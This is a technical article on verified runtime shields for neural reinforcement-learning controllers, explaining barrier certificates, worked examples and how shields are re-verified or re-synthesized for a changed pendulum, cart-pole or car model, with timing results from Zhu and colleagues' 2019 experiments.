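# Re-synthesizing verified safety shields when the environment or the safety requirement changes

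## What is a verified shield, and what can change around it?

A shield is a runtime component that checks each of a controller's actions before the machine carries it out, and replaces the action if it could lead to an unsafe state. Shields often guard controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself to collect more. A verified shield comes with a mathematical proof that the machine never enters any of a stated set of forbidden states while the shield is running. The proof is about a model of the machine and its surroundings. If the machine carries a heavier load or an obstacle is put in its path, the model no longer fits, so the proof no longer applies. Re-synthesis means computing a new shield, with a new proof, for the changed model, while keeping the same controller.

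Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that run indefinitely and respond to their surroundings. Alshiekh and colleagues combined shields with deep reinforcement learning in 2018. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, illustrates the classical construction with a delivery drone on a grid. An algorithm first marks the cells in which the drone has hit a building. It then works backwards, marking every cell from which the wind could force the drone into a marked cell regardless of the drone's action. When no more cells can be marked, the drone can stay safe indefinitely from any unmarked cell, because each has at least one action that keeps the drone among the unmarked cells whichever way the wind blows. The shield permits only such actions. This method works for a finite number of states, and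 current versions can handle billions, but it does not apply directly to a machine whose position and speed vary continuously.

### The pendulum and its neural policy

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) built shields for continuous systems. Their running example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright on its pivot. The pendulum is the plant, the physical system under control. Its state s consists of the angle η from the vertical and the angular velocity ω. The differential equation ṡ = f(s, a) gives the rate at which the state changes under a control action a. The pendulum's mass and length are constants in that equation.

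A digital controller acts at fixed intervals, so the model moves in steps. If each step lasts t and the action is held constant during it, Euler's method approximates the next state as s′ = s + f(s, a) · t. The authors note that this approximation can be poor where f is highly nonlinear. They also replace the non-polynomial terms of the pendulum's equation with Taylor expansions. Even before the environment or the safety requirement changes, any proof built on the model is a proof about these approximate equations.

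The environment model consists of the equations and two sets of states. The initial set S₀ holds the states from which the system may start. For the pendulum, these have an angle within 20° of upright and an angular velocity within 20° per second. The unsafe set Sᵤ holds the states that the system must never enter, which for the pendulum are those at or beyond 90° in angle or 90° per second in velocity. Zhu and colleagues call this model the "environment context" and write it C[·], where the dot marks the place for a controller.

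The controller is a neural policy, a neural network that takes η and ω as input and returns an action. Training sets the network's weights to maximise the total reward over many simulated runs. Each run is finite, and the runs start from finitely many points of a continuous initial set. A network that kept the pendulum up in all of them may still drop it from an untested starting angle, or after running longer than any simulation did. An engineer also can't tell whether the network is safe from its weights, which bear no visible relation to the controller's purpose. Zhu and colleagues tried the neural network verifiers available at the time and found them ineffective over an unlimited time horizon with complex dynamics.

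Fully automatic tools still mostly prove safety only over a bounded time horizon. They compute the set of states that the network and plant can reach together, one step after another, and each step adds some approximation error. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, attributes the limit to these errors compounding. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) prove a neural controller safe for all time by splitting the proof in two. One half shows that any controller satisfying a certain specification keeps the system safe. The other half, which a specialised solver handles, shows that the particular network satisfies the specification. In their example, a network steers a car in a crosswind that shifts by at most 1 per unit of time, with a position sensor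 that errs by at most 0.25. The car never leaves the road provided that, for sensor readings of at most 3.25 in absolute value, the network's output stays within 1.25 of the previous reading minus twice the current one.

Such a proof depends on an environment model, as a shield's proof does. The specification is derived from assumptions about the wind and the sensor, so a stronger wind may require a stricter specification, which the old network may not satisfy. The network itself would then have to change, whereas with a shield it may be possible to change something much smaller.

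### The program, the invariant and the runtime rule

Zhu and colleagues make no attempt to prove the network safe. They use it as an oracle, a source of example actions, and fit a short program to imitate it. For the pendulum they fix the program's shape in advance as θ₁η + θ₂ω, a sketch whose two numbers the synthesizer must fill in, and the search returns

P(η, ω) = −12.05η − 5.87ω.

A person can read this program. If the pendulum leans to the right and is moving further right, both terms are negative and the motor pushes hard to the left. The program doesn't need to balance the pendulum as elegantly as the network does, because it only has to keep the system safe. In earlier experiments cited in the paper, a robot under a linear controller could not learn an efficient walk, but it could stand up, which is enough for a shield.

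The program still needs a proof, and the proof takes the form of an inductive invariant: a set of states that contains the initial set, excludes the unsafe set, and is never left once entered while the program is in control. Since the states are infinitely many, the synthesizer describes the set with a formula, E(s) ≤ 0, where E is a polynomial in the state variables. A function that does this work is a barrier certificate. It must meet three conditions:

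- E(s) > 0 for every s in Sᵤ. The function is positive on all unsafe states (the unsafe-set condition).
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every s in S₀. It is zero or negative wherever the system may start (the initial-set condition).
- E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 whenever the program takes the system from s to s′ in one time step. The function never increases along the system's motion (the non-increase condition).

Safety follows by induction. E is at most zero at the start and no step raises it, so it stays at most zero. Since E is positive on every unsafe state, the system can never be in one. The argument holds for any number of steps and does not require computing which states the system reaches.

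The technique comes from control theory. Prajna and Jadbabaie proposed it in 2004, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete jumps. They give two versions of the non-increase condition for continuous motion. The looser version applies only on the boundary, where the function equals zero, and the stricter one applies everywhere. The stricter version rules out more candidate functions, so a search may fail on a system that is safe. But any weighted average of two functions that satisfy it also satisfies it, and because of this convexity, efficient optimization software can do the search. Zhu and colleagues use the stricter version.

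The pendulum's polynomials can have degree up to four in η and ω, which leaves fifteen coefficients to find. In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) print a complete six-line shield of this design for a quadcopter. One line holds the fifteen-term polynomial and another holds the linear program, −0.12η − 0.97ω. When the quadcopter is at rest and level, both variables are zero and the polynomial equals −16.13, which is well inside the invariant.

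The program and invariant together form a programmatic shield. At each time step, the network takes the current state s and outputs an action. The shield uses the environment model to predict the next state s′ under that action and evaluates E(s′). If E(s′) is zero or negative, the shield sends the network's action to the motor. Otherwise, it sends P(s) instead, which counts as one intervention. P(s) is safe because the system is still inside the invariant at s, and the non-increase condition guarantees that one step under P keeps it there.

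The network can take any action, including ones the program would never take, as long as the predicted state stays inside the invariant. The proof does not depend on the network, so the guarantee would still hold if an engineer replaced the network, though the shield might intervene more often because the program was fitted to the old network's behaviour. For the same reason, the method needs only the network's inputs and outputs. Shi and colleagues point out that a shield may therefore be the only practical remedy when a vendor's network is proprietary and its parameters are unavailable.

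The invariant is usually much smaller than the region the safety requirement permits. A pendulum at 80° and still falling has not yet violated the requirement, but if the program can no longer bring it back, the invariant must exclude that state. In the 90° version of the problem, excluding such states did not restrict the network in simulation, because it was trained well enough that the shield never intervened.

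### Four kinds of change

All of this holds for one environment model. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, if the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the system out of it. The same review lists maintaining guarantees in a changing world among the field's open problems. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise says that a key limitation of existing shields is their fixed model, which designers assume to be correct. Its method repairs the logical assumptions behind a shield while the system runs.

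A change can affect the model in four places. One is the plant's parameters, which may differ from those in the equations. A heavier pendulum responds less to the same push, and a longer one falls at a different rate. Zhu and colleagues tried both, as well as a longer pole balancing on a cart. The states and the requirement stay the same, but each action now leads to a different next state.

The unsafe set can grow while the system's dynamics stay the same. A Segway tilted at 80° is as unacceptable as one that has fallen, so Zhu and colleagues tighten the limits on angle and angular velocity from 90 to 30 and synthesize a second shield for the existing network. An obstacle on the road also enlarges the unsafe set for a self-driving car, because positions that were safe now cause a collision.

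The initial set may also grow. For example, a rider might step on while the Segway is leaning at 25°. The 2019 proof covers starts within 20°, so a 25° start may or may not fall inside the invariant. Zhu and colleagues tested changes to the plant and the unsafe set, so their experiments give no direct evidence about a larger initial set.

Disturbances are the remaining kind of change. They are influences on the motion that the controller does not choose and cannot predict exactly, such as gusts of wind. The model represents them with an extra term, ṡ = f(s, a) + d, where d may take any value between fixed bounds. In Zhu and colleagues' lane-keeping example, the disturbance is the curvature of the road. A proof for this model covers every disturbance within the bounds, so a change matters only when it pushes d beyond them. Zhu and colleagues assume that the system can estimate tight bounds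 at runtime by fitting a probability distribution to what it observes, which is a strong assumption for rare, large disturbances.

Whether something counts as a plant parameter or a disturbance is partly a modelling choice. Prajna and Jadbabaie treat an uncertain parameter as a disturbance that stays constant over time. An engineer who knows only that riders weigh between 50 and 100 kilograms could therefore put the whole range into the model and prove safety for all of them, if a certificate that general exists. Proving safety for a single weight is easier, but the engineer has to repeat the proof for the next rider.

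### What Zhu and colleagues claim

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) claims that, when the environment changes, synthesizing a new program is "substantially easier to achieve than training a new neural network policy from scratch". In reporting the experiments, the paper restricts this claim to cases where the environment "slightly changes", and elsewhere it refers to "reasonable changes to the environment". Readers have to infer what counts as slight or reasonable from the examples: a somewhat heavier or longer pendulum, a longer pole, and an added obstacle.

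The abstract makes a stronger claim, that the system stays safe even in "unanticipated or previously unobserved environments". That can only mean environments that nobody anticipated when training the network, because the synthesizer cannot start until someone supplies the new equations and the new unsafe set, and its proof applies only to those. For unknown dynamics, the authors refer to existing algorithms that infer a model from experiments on the running system, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the inferred model is.

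Even with those limitations, the claim is useful because the alternative is to retrain the network. A network that must obey a tighter limit has to learn to avoid actions that its earlier training rewarded. This requires new training runs, and often retuning the training parameters or even changing the network's structure. The retrained network still has no safety proof, so it needs its own shield. If building a new shield for the old network takes little work, an operator can restore a proved guarantee after each change without retraining.

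Re-synthesis does not restore performance. The old network learned its task in the old environment, and Zhu and colleagues rely on it remaining "a reasonable approximation to the desired behavior" in the new one. If it does not, the shield intervenes more and more often, and a two-term linear program that was not chosen for its performance on the task ends up controlling the machine.

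## Which parts of a safety proof does a change break?

Each of the three conditions on a barrier certificate involves only part of the environment model. The unsafe-set condition constrains the polynomial E on the unsafe set, and the initial-set condition constrains it on the initial set. Only the non-increase condition contains the plant's equations and the disturbance, because it compares E before and after a time step. A change to one part of the model therefore usually leaves two of the three conditions intact.

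| Change | Condition at risk | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Larger unsafe set | Unsafe-set | E is positive on the added unsafe states |
| Larger initial set | Initial-set | E is zero or negative on the added initial states |
| New plant parameters | Non-increase | E does not increase under the new equations |
| Wider disturbance bounds | Non-increase | E does not increase under the added disturbances |
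| Smaller unsafe set, smaller initial set or narrower disturbance bounds | None | Nothing |

The same division holds for other versions of the method. In the classical theorem, as *Construction of Parametric Barrier Functions for Dynamical Systems using Interval Analysis* (2015) states it, only the third condition has to hold for every possible disturbance. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) relies on a similar split for neural network certificates.

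An engineer can therefore start with re-verification, which means keeping the old program and the old E and checking the condition at risk. This is easier than synthesis because the engineer already has every number in the program and the polynomial, so they only have to test an inequality. If the inequality holds, the old proof is valid for the new model. If it fails, the old program may still be safe, and a different E might prove it.

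*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* does not report any such check for the longer pole or the heavier pendulum. Zhu and colleagues synthesized a new shield each time, so their experiments don't show how often the change had broken the old one. For the Segway, however, the old invariant includes states beyond the new 30° limit, so it can't be reused unchanged.

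Changes in the last row of the table reduce performance but not safety. If someone removes an obstacle from the road, the old shield still overrides the network near where the obstacle stood. The proof remains correct, but it covers a stricter requirement than the new one.

Some changes don't fit into a single row. A moving obstacle adds its position and speed to the state. The old E has no terms for them, so the engineer has to set up all three conditions again. A weaker motor counts as a change in the dynamics, because the program's actions no longer have their full effect.

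### An example with one variable

A system with a single state variable is small enough to check by hand. Let x be the deviation of some quantity from its target, and let each time step change it to

x′ = g·x + u.

The action u is limited to |u| ≤ 1.2. The plant parameter g determines how fast a deviation grows without correction. The system starts with |x| ≤ 1, and the unsafe set is |x| > 3. The shield's program is u = −0.6x and its certificate is E = x² − 4, so the invariant E ≤ 0 is the set |x| ≤ 2. Inside that set, the program always keeps u within its limit.

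Suppose g is 1.1 when the engineer builds the shield. Under the program, x′ = 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x. Every step halves the deviation and lowers E by 0.75x², so the non-increase condition holds. E is at most −3 on the initial set and greater than 5 on the unsafe set, so the other two conditions hold with room to spare.

If g rises to 1.5, the program gives x′ = 0.9x. E still falls, by 0.19x² per step, so the old proof holds unchanged. But the shield's one-step prediction must use the new value of g. With the old value, the shield could approve network actions that take the system out of the invariant.

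At g = 1.7 the program gives x′ = 1.1x and E rises. The old program is unsafe here, not just unproved. A system that starts at x = 1 passes 2 on the eighth step. From then on the program's output exceeds the motor's limit, and x passes 3 on the eleventh step. A stronger program, u = −0.8x, restores x′ = 0.9x. It reaches the motor's limit at |x| = 1.5, so the new invariant is |x| ≤ 1.5, which still contains the initial set. This change therefore calls for re-synthesis, with a new program and a new certificate.

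With g = 2.5, no shield can cover the initial set. At a positive x, a controller can push back with at most 1.2, which moves the system to 2.5x − 1.2. This is no larger than x only if x ≤ 0.8. A system that starts at x = 1 therefore moves to at least 1.3, then 2.05, then 3.925, whatever the controller does. The engineer would have to fit a stronger motor or restrict where the system may start.

The old program works as long as g − 0.6 lies between −1 and 1, so it fails once g exceeds 1.6. For any g above 1, the largest deviation any controller can hold is 1.2/(g − 1), which drops below 1 when g exceeds 2.2. So a new program is necessary and possible when g is above 1.6 and no greater than 2.2.

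### Moving the boundary and keeping the program

A larger unsafe set does not always require a new program. If E never increases along any transition, then a system with E ≤ −c at one step still has E ≤ −c at the next. So for every c ≥ 0, the set E ≤ −c is an invariant of the same program, and these sets are nested inside the invariant the engineer already proved. Zhu and colleagues do not report using this shortcut, but it follows directly from their non-increase condition.

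If the unsafe set in the earlier one-variable system with g = 1.1 grows to |x| > 1.5, the old invariant |x| ≤ 2 contains unsafe states. With c = 2.56, the condition E ≤ −c becomes x² ≤ 1.44, or |x| ≤ 1.2. This set contains the initial set and excludes the new unsafe set, and the program u = −0.6x keeps the system inside it. Any c between 1.75 and 3 also works. The smallest value, 1.75, gives the largest invariant, |x| ≤ 1.5, which restricts the network least.

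In general, −c must be at least the maximum of E on the initial set and less than every value of E on the unsafe set. Finding these two bounds for a known polynomial is a much smaller problem than searching for a program and a certificate. If E is higher somewhere on the initial set than somewhere on the unsafe set, no c works and the shortcut fails.

The boundary can also move outwards. Zhu and colleagues require the non-increase condition on every transition, including those that start outside the invariant, so a positive level also gives an invariant. If the one-variable system might start anywhere in |x| ≤ 2.5, the engineer can use E ≤ 2.25. The motor's limit matters in the added states. At x = 2.5, the motor limits the program's command of −1.5 to −1.2, but the next state is 1.55, so E still falls. Moving the boundary outwards also makes a shield less strict after its unsafe set has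 shrunk.

With more than one variable, whether the shortcut works depends on the shape of E. The Segway's angle and angular velocity can both start as high as 20, and neither may reach 30. If the level sets of E were circles, the smallest one containing all the starting states would just fit, with a radius of 28.3. Axis-aligned ellipses would have to be almost circular, because any ellipse that contains the starting states reaches 30 if one axis is more than about 12% longer than the other. The actual certificate is a degree-four polynomial with less regular level sets, so only a calculation with its coefficients could show whether the shortcut works.

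Some of Zhu and colleagues' shields combine several programs, each with its own E and region. Each region can then have its own c, but together the shrunken regions must still cover the initial set.

The shortcut depends on the stricter of the two non-increase conditions that Prajna and Jadbabaie proposed. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) uses the looser one, which applies only where the barrier function equals zero. Consider the continuous system ẋ = x − x³, which moves towards zero when |x| is above 1 and away from zero when |x| is between 0 and 1. The function x² − 4 passes the looser test because the system moves inwards at |x| = 2. But the smaller set |x| ≤ 0.5 is not invariant, because the system can leave it and approach |x| = 1. The stricter condition therefore also makes it easier to handle a later change to the unsafe set.

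### What a robustness margin gains and costs

An engineer who expects small changes can cover them in the original proof, usually by adding a disturbance to the model. In the one-variable system, the motion becomes x′ = g·x + u + d, where d can take any value between −D and D. With g = 1.1 and the old program, a system at |x| = 2 moves to a state where |x′| is at most 0.5 · 2 + D, so it stays within the invariant |x| ≤ 2 as long as D is at most 1.

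An error in g acts like a disturbance. If the true value is g + δ, the extra motion is δ·x, which is at most 2|δ| inside the invariant. A proof for disturbances up to 1 therefore covers errors up to 0.5, or every g between 0.6 and 1.6. The upper limit matches the direct calculation, but the lower limit is higher than necessary, because the program works down to g = −0.4. The disturbance proof assumes that the error always pushes in the worst direction, whereas a small drop in g makes the system easier to control.

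The same margin has to cover all sources of error combined. If real gusts can push the system by up to 0.4, only 0.6 remains for an error in g, and the highest g the proof covers falls from 1.6 to 1.4.

Disturbances also limit the level-set shortcut. A gust of 0.4 at x = 0 raises E from −4 to −3.84, so E no longer falls on every step, and the engineer has to prove the weaker statement that no step leaves |x| ≤ 2. Smaller sets need their own check. With gusts up to 0.4, the set |x| ≤ r is invariant under the program only if 0.5r + 0.4 ≤ r, so r must be at least 0.8.

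A margin makes the shield less permissive, which means that it approves fewer of the network's actions. If the shield must allow for gusts of 0.4, it can approve an action only when the predicted next state lies within 1.6 of the target, instead of 2. The choice of program adds a further cost. For a program of the form u = −k·x, a larger k tolerates a higher g but reaches the motor's limit sooner:

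| Program | Values of g it tolerates | Invariant |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.6x | −0.4 to 1.6 | x between −2 and 2 |
| u = −0.8x | −0.2 to 1.8 | x between −1.5 and 1.5 |
| u = −1.2x | 0.2 to 2.2 | x between −1 and 1 |

No program can avoid this, because at g = 2.2 no controller can hold a deviation larger than 1. An engineer who wants one proof that covers every g up to 2.2 has to accept an invariant half as wide as the original, even if g always stays at 1.1.

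*Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) defines a system as robustly safe if it remains safe when its possible motions are enlarged by a margin ε. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) transfers a barrier function from a simple model to a more complex one without redesigning it, using a margin that grows with the state's distance from danger.

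In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off in simulation. They used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes how close to the unsafe set a worst-case disturbance could force the system within a time limit. A neural network learns this function and is trained to satisfy the safety inequality with a margin ε. They prove that if the network satisfies the inequality with this margin everywhere, the result stays valid for any plant whose dynamics change the relevant term in the inequality by at most ε. As with barrier certificates, their other conditions do not involve the dynamics.

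Givens and colleagues trained safety filters with margins of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 and tested them on an aircraft avoiding a pursuer. The pursuer was faster than the filter assumed by a fraction M, and the evading aircraft was slower by the same fraction. Each filter's collision rate held steady until M roughly equaled its margin, then rose. The overlap between the computed danger region and the true one fell roughly in proportion to the margin. These results support the theory but are not a formal proof for the trained networks, which violated the untightened inequality at 1% to 3% of the sampled points in the main experiments.

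Choosing the size of the margin is the hard part in practice. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, note that too small a margin gives too little protection, while too large a margin may leave the controller with no permissible action. Their method starts with a large margin the engineer already knows is safe and collects evidence for smaller ones while the system runs. At every step, it compares the predicted safety value of the next state with the observed one.

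In Trakas and colleagues' worked example, the evidence starts at 1. Each step on which the prediction error stays within the candidate margin multiplies it by 1.05, and each step on which the error is larger multiplies it by 0.55. The method accepts the candidate when the evidence reaches 20, which takes 62 steps in a row within the margin. If the error had at least a 10% chance of exceeding the margin at every step, the method would have at most a 5% chance of ever accepting the candidate. This guarantee is weaker than a barrier certificate's because it tolerates occasional violations. It also covers only past steps, so they add a buffer in case the risk grows later.

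### How much change can a verified controller tolerate?

An engineer can test how large a change a finished controller withstands instead of choosing a margin in advance. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, define a controller's tolerance as the largest set of parameter deviations under which the system still meets its requirement. They consider it intractable to compute this exactly for a neural policy treated as a black box, so they search in simulation for the smallest deviation, such as a change in how strongly a car responds to steering commands, that causes a violation. Finding a violation shows that the controller does not tolerate that deviation, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exists.

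The fixed program in a programmatic shield is much simpler than a network, so its tolerance is easier to compute. In the one-variable example, the tolerance is exactly the interval from −0.4 to 1.6.

Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, compute a similar quantity for systems with fixed behaviour. They define resilience as the largest disturbance bound under which every possible run meets the requirement. In one example, a car following another must bring its speed and the gap between the cars into a target range within four steps, while staying inside a wider safe range. They use a solver to check whether any sequence of disturbances within a given bound can break the requirement, and narrow down the bound by bisection.

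The solver found a resilience of 0.0121. This corresponds to an error of ±0.012 metres per second in the speed of the car in front, which is almost none, or ±16.6 newtons in a constant force term, which is about a third of its nominal value of 51. A cruder method, based on linear approximations, gave a resilience of only 0.0042, so an engineer who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the old proof had failed. Both figures cover only four time steps. A follow-up, *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), describes how to choose a controller that maximises the tolerated disturbance.

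In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) fix the tolerance first and then look for the largest region in which they can prove it. For an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kilograms, their proof holds when the torque that reaches the pendulum differs from the commanded torque by up to 25%, even if the error varies from moment to moment. Changing the mass has nearly the same effect as a torque error, except that it also changes the damping term. Ignoring that term, the 25% range corresponds to masses between 0.12 and 0.20 kilograms.

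They prove stability, but part of the proof is that the system never leaves the region, which a shield's invariant must also guarantee. The region had an area of 6.0 (radians of angle times radians per second of velocity) with the initial controller, and training the controller and the certificate together enlarged it to 8.1. For the same pendulum with a bounded torque disturbance and no error in the torque's strength, the areas were 8.2 and 12.5. The two tests prove somewhat different properties, but Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the smaller initial region to the need to cover every plant in the range. The robust version took 115 minutes to compute, 96 of them for verification.

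Such figures are used outside research. According to *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024), aerospace regulators commonly state their robustness requirements as margins, including how much the strength of the control signal can change before the system becomes unstable.

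## How is a new shield synthesized without retraining, and how long does it take?

If the old certificate fails and no shift of its boundary can fix it, the engineer needs a new program and a new proof. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* obtains both by rerunning the procedure that built the original shield on an edited environment model. The edit can be as small as changing one constant for a heavier pendulum, or two numbers for a stricter limit on the Segway.

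The synthesizer receives the edited model, the old neural network and the program's sketch. It then alternates between a random search, which fills in the sketch's numbers, and a solver, which looks for a certificate for the resulting program.

### Fitting a program to the old network

The search scores each candidate program P by running it in the edited model and recording the states the system passes through. At each safe state s, the score falls by (P(s) − π(s))², the squared difference between the program's action and the network's action π(s). At each unsafe state, it falls by a very large constant instead. The best-scoring program therefore keeps the simulated runs out of the unsafe set and otherwise acts as much like the network as its simple form allows.

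The candidate program drives the simulation, and the network only supplies actions for comparison. This matters because a crude program takes the pendulum to angles it would never reach under the network's control, and the program needs good example actions there too.

All the numbers in the sketch start at zero. The search creates two versions of them, one with a small random shift added and one with the same shift subtracted. It simulates both and moves the numbers towards the version with the better score, repeating this until the numbers settle. The search uses only scores from simulation, so it works even though the score drops suddenly when a run enters the unsafe set and the network is a black box.

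One difficulty specific to re-synthesis is that the network learned its actions in the old environment, and they may be wrong in the new one. Suppose the network in the earlier one-variable system acts like u = −0.6x, which was safe at g = 1.1. At g = 1.7, the same actions let a deviation grow by 10% per step. If the simulated runs start at x = 1 and last ten steps, x never passes 3, so the penalty never applies and the search returns the unsafe program u = −0.6x.

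Longer runs trigger the penalty and push the multiplier up towards 0.7, the value at which deviations stop growing. Raising it further would only lower the score, because the program would be less like the network. So the search tends to stop close to 0.7, where simulation can't reliably show whether the program is safe. With runs of 50 steps, a multiplier of 0.69 still passes, although the deviation grows by 1% per step and eventually reaches the unsafe set.

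### Solving for the certificate

Once the program's numbers are fixed, the synthesizer searches for the polynomial E by sum-of-squares programming. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative, so finding such a sum proves an inequality for infinitely many states at once. The solver treats the coefficients of E as unknowns and uses convex optimization to find values that reduce each condition on the certificate to a sum of squares.

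The one-variable system at g = 1.1, with E = x² − 4 and the program u = −0.6x, shows how the reduction works:

- For the non-increase condition, E(x) − E(x′) = x² − (0.5x)² = 0.75x², which is already a square.
- The unsafe states satisfy x² − 9 > 0. Subtracting this expression from E leaves the constant 5, so E is greater than 5 on every unsafe state.
- The initial states satisfy 1 − x² ≥ 0. Subtracting this expression from −E leaves the constant 3, so E is at most −3 on every initial state.

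In general, the solver may multiply the expression that describes a set by another sum of squares, which it also has to find, but here the multiplier is 1.

The same calculation fails when the program is wrong. At g = 1.7, the program u = −0.6x gives x′ = 1.1x, ignoring the motor's limit. For E = ax² + b, the difference E(x) − E(x′) is −0.21ax², which is nonnegative for every x only if a ≤ 0. E is then largest at x = 0. Since x = 0 is an initial state, E must be at most zero there, so it is at most zero everywhere, including on the unsafe states, where it has to be positive. No choice of a and b works, and the solver reports failure. With u = −0.8x, the difference becomes 0.19ax², which is nonnegative for a = 1.

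Zhu and colleagues fix the program before using the solver to find the certificate, because the unknown coefficients of E then enter every condition linearly, which makes the problem convex. If the solver also had to choose the program's numbers, the conditions would contain products of unknowns, and convex optimization would no longer apply directly. They therefore choose the program by random search, which does not guarantee finding the best answer.

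The problem grows quickly with the number of state variables. A degree-four polynomial has 15 coefficients for the pendulum's two variables and 70 for the four variables of a cart-pole, a cart that moves to balance a pole. E(s′) is larger still, because the synthesizer substitutes the plant's equations into E. If the pendulum's equation has a cubic term, E(s′) has degree 12 and up to 91 terms.

### Splitting the initial set

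If the solver finds no certificate, the synthesizer tries an easier version of the problem. It picks one initial state and draws a box around it, large enough at first to hold the whole initial set. After each failure, it halves the box's size, fits a new program for the starting states inside, and attempts another proof. A smaller box helps because a linear program can specialize when it has fewer starting states to handle. The unsafe set stays the same, so the synthesizer never relaxes the safety requirement.

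Once a proof succeeds, the synthesizer stores the program with its invariant and checks whether any initial state lies outside all the invariants proved so far. If one does, that state becomes the centre of the next box. The procedure ends when the invariants together cover the initial set. The finished shield is a chain of if-statements that finds an invariant containing the current state and applies the program paired with it. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, the Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, needs two linear programs.

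Every new box requires another random search and at least one more proof attempt, so the total time is hard to predict from the size of a change. A small change that forces the synthesizer to split the initial set can take longer than a large one that does not.

### What carries over from the old shield

| Part | After a change |
|---|---|
| Neural network | Kept, and used as a source of example actions |
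| Shape of the program | Kept |
| Degree of the polynomial E | Kept |
| Numbers in the program | Recomputed, starting from zero |
| Coefficients of E | Recomputed |
| Division of the initial set into regions | Recomputed |

The algorithm published by Zhu and colleagues searches for each new shield from scratch, although they describe building new shields "from existing ones". It doesn't take the old program or certificate as input, and every search starts with the parameters at zero. The engineer reuses the network and the choices of form that worked the first time, such as the degree of a polynomial. Those choices have some value, since too low a degree can make the solver time out, but they don't shorten the calculation itself.

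Starting from the old numbers might well be faster after a small change. In the one-variable example, the old multiplier of 0.6 is much closer to a safe value of 0.7 than zero is. Shi and colleagues describe a related method, Aegis, which starts its search from a good controller. For a pendulum with a 30° limit, the starting controller was not quite safe, and the search corrected it by changing its two numbers by about 1% each. That was a first-time synthesis, so it doesn't measure the benefit after a change, but it shows that an unsafe program can be close to a safe one.

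### The pendulum with a 30° limit

The Segway example tests whether a new shield can protect an old network under a stricter requirement. After tightening the limits from 90 to 30, Zhu and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, with and without the new shield.

The pendulum entered the unsafe set 41 times without the shield and never with it. The shield overrode the network 414 times in 5 million decisions, or about once every 12,000 steps and about ten times for each violation it prevented.

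The proof already implies that there should be no violations. The simulation uses the same equations as the proof, so the result confirms that the software works as intended but can't reveal an error in the equations. The number of interventions is more informative because no proof bounds it. It was low because the old network already kept the pendulum almost upright. A network that balanced the pendulum by swinging it through 60° would have been just as safe under the old limit, but the new shield would have had to override it constantly.

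### Four timed changes

For their timed experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained larger networks, with hidden layers of 1,200 and 900 neurons, so that each would be close to optimal in its original environment. Training each network took at least 1,500 seconds. They then changed the environment, synthesized a new shield and simulated 1,000 runs. They did all of this on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor and 64 gigabytes of memory.

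| Change | Failures without the shield in 1,000 runs | Time to synthesize the new shield | Training time divided by synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | at least 6.3 |
| Pendulum, 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | at least 2.6 |
| Pendulum, 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | at least 3.1 |
| Self-driving car, added obstacle | 203 | 392 s | at least 3.8 |

The new shields prevented all of these failures. The car's shield had to intervene far more often than the cart-pole's, which intervened only eight times.

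The failure counts don't measure how much harm each change did, because a network can also fail in its original environment. A smaller cart-pole network in the same paper failed 47 times in 1,000 runs in its unchanged environment, many more than the larger network did with a longer pole. Some of the pendulum's failures might also have occurred without any change. The car's failures are easier to attribute to the obstacle, because nothing in training had given the network a reason to avoid that part of the road.

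The times, between four and ten minutes, are more useful. Most of that time probably goes into simulation. In a separate test in the paper, proving a degree-four invariant for the pendulum took about 23 seconds, which leaves several minutes for the random search and any failed attempts. Simulated runs are independent, so a computer with more processor cores could shorten the simulation considerably.

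The table gives one time for each of four changes on three systems, which is a small sample. The search is random, so a second attempt could be faster or slower. The table also doesn't show how the time grows with the size of the change. Synthesizing a shield for a pendulum that is 0.6 kilograms heavier might take the same ten minutes, or the synthesizer might have to split the initial set several times.

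### Was this faster than retraining in 2019?

The ratios in the table compare synthesis time in the changed environment with the 1,500 seconds of training in the original one. Zhu and colleagues did not time the retraining of any network for a longer pole, a heavier pendulum or an obstacle.

The true retraining time could be longer if the training settings no longer worked and an engineer had to search for new ones, which is the paper's main argument against retraining. It could be much shorter if the engineer continued training the old network instead of starting with random weights, because a network that can balance a one-metre pole has already learned most of what balancing a slightly longer one requires. The paper's comparison leaves out this option because its claim is about training "from scratch".

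The paper's own first-time results also show that synthesis is not always faster than training. With smaller networks, synthesis took longer on three of the fifteen benchmarks:

| System | Training | First-time synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 962 s | 1,107 s |
| Cart-pole | 990 s | 998 s |
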